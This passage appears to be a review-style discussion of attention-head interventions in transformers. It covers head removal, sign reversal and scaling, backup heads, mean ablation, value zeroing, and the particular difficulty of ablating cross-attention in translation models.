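In their January 2026 review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng argue that interventions such as removing a head provide better evidence than attention maps, because they change the model instead of only observing it. Their discussion of the method's limits is useful, but their summaries of earlier experiments are not always accurate. For example, they report that Voita, Talbot and colleagues found positional heads to be among the least important, although those heads largely matched the ones that relevance propagation ranked highest.

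Interventions can also strengthen or reverse a head's contribution. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues (2025), who identified colour-related heads in a vision-language model. Reversing the sign of these heads' contributions made the model leave colours out of its descriptions, and multiplying the contributions by five filled the descriptions with colour words. This shows more than removing the heads would, because the output changed in a predictable direction. The researchers chose the heads by what each adds to the output, not by how sharp its attention is.

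Removing a head mainly tests whether the model needs it, not whether the head is enough to produce the behaviour. Removal can also make a head seem less important than it is. If two heads supply the same information, removing one may change nothing, even if removing both does serious damage. Some backup heads become active only when another head is missing, so the damaged model may work differently from the original.

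Setting a head's output to zero can also make the head seem more important than it is, because later layers may receive a combination of inputs that did not occur in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Researchers can reduce this problem by substituting the head's average output, though that average may still be unusual for a particular text.

Removing a whole head also doesn't show which position its information came from, or which of its functions mattered if it has several. Value zeroing is more specific because it removes only one position's contribution. For the head that attends to "left", a researcher could zero the value vector at that position, in this head alone, and see whether "parti" becomes less probable. To check that the vector still represents "left", they would also have to change the word in the source sentence, as Luger and colleagues did when they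 replaced "Ivory Coast" with other countries.

Kadem and Zheng note that almost all research on removing heads concerns self-attention. The experiment by Kim, Besacier and colleagues on a five-language translation model is one of the few exceptions. Cross-attention is harder to isolate because it depends on both the encoder and the decoder. Removing an encoder head changes cross-attention's keys and values, and removing a decoder self-attention head changes its queries. If the translation gets worse, the removed head may have been important itself, or removing it may have made the cross-attention heads attend to the wrong words.
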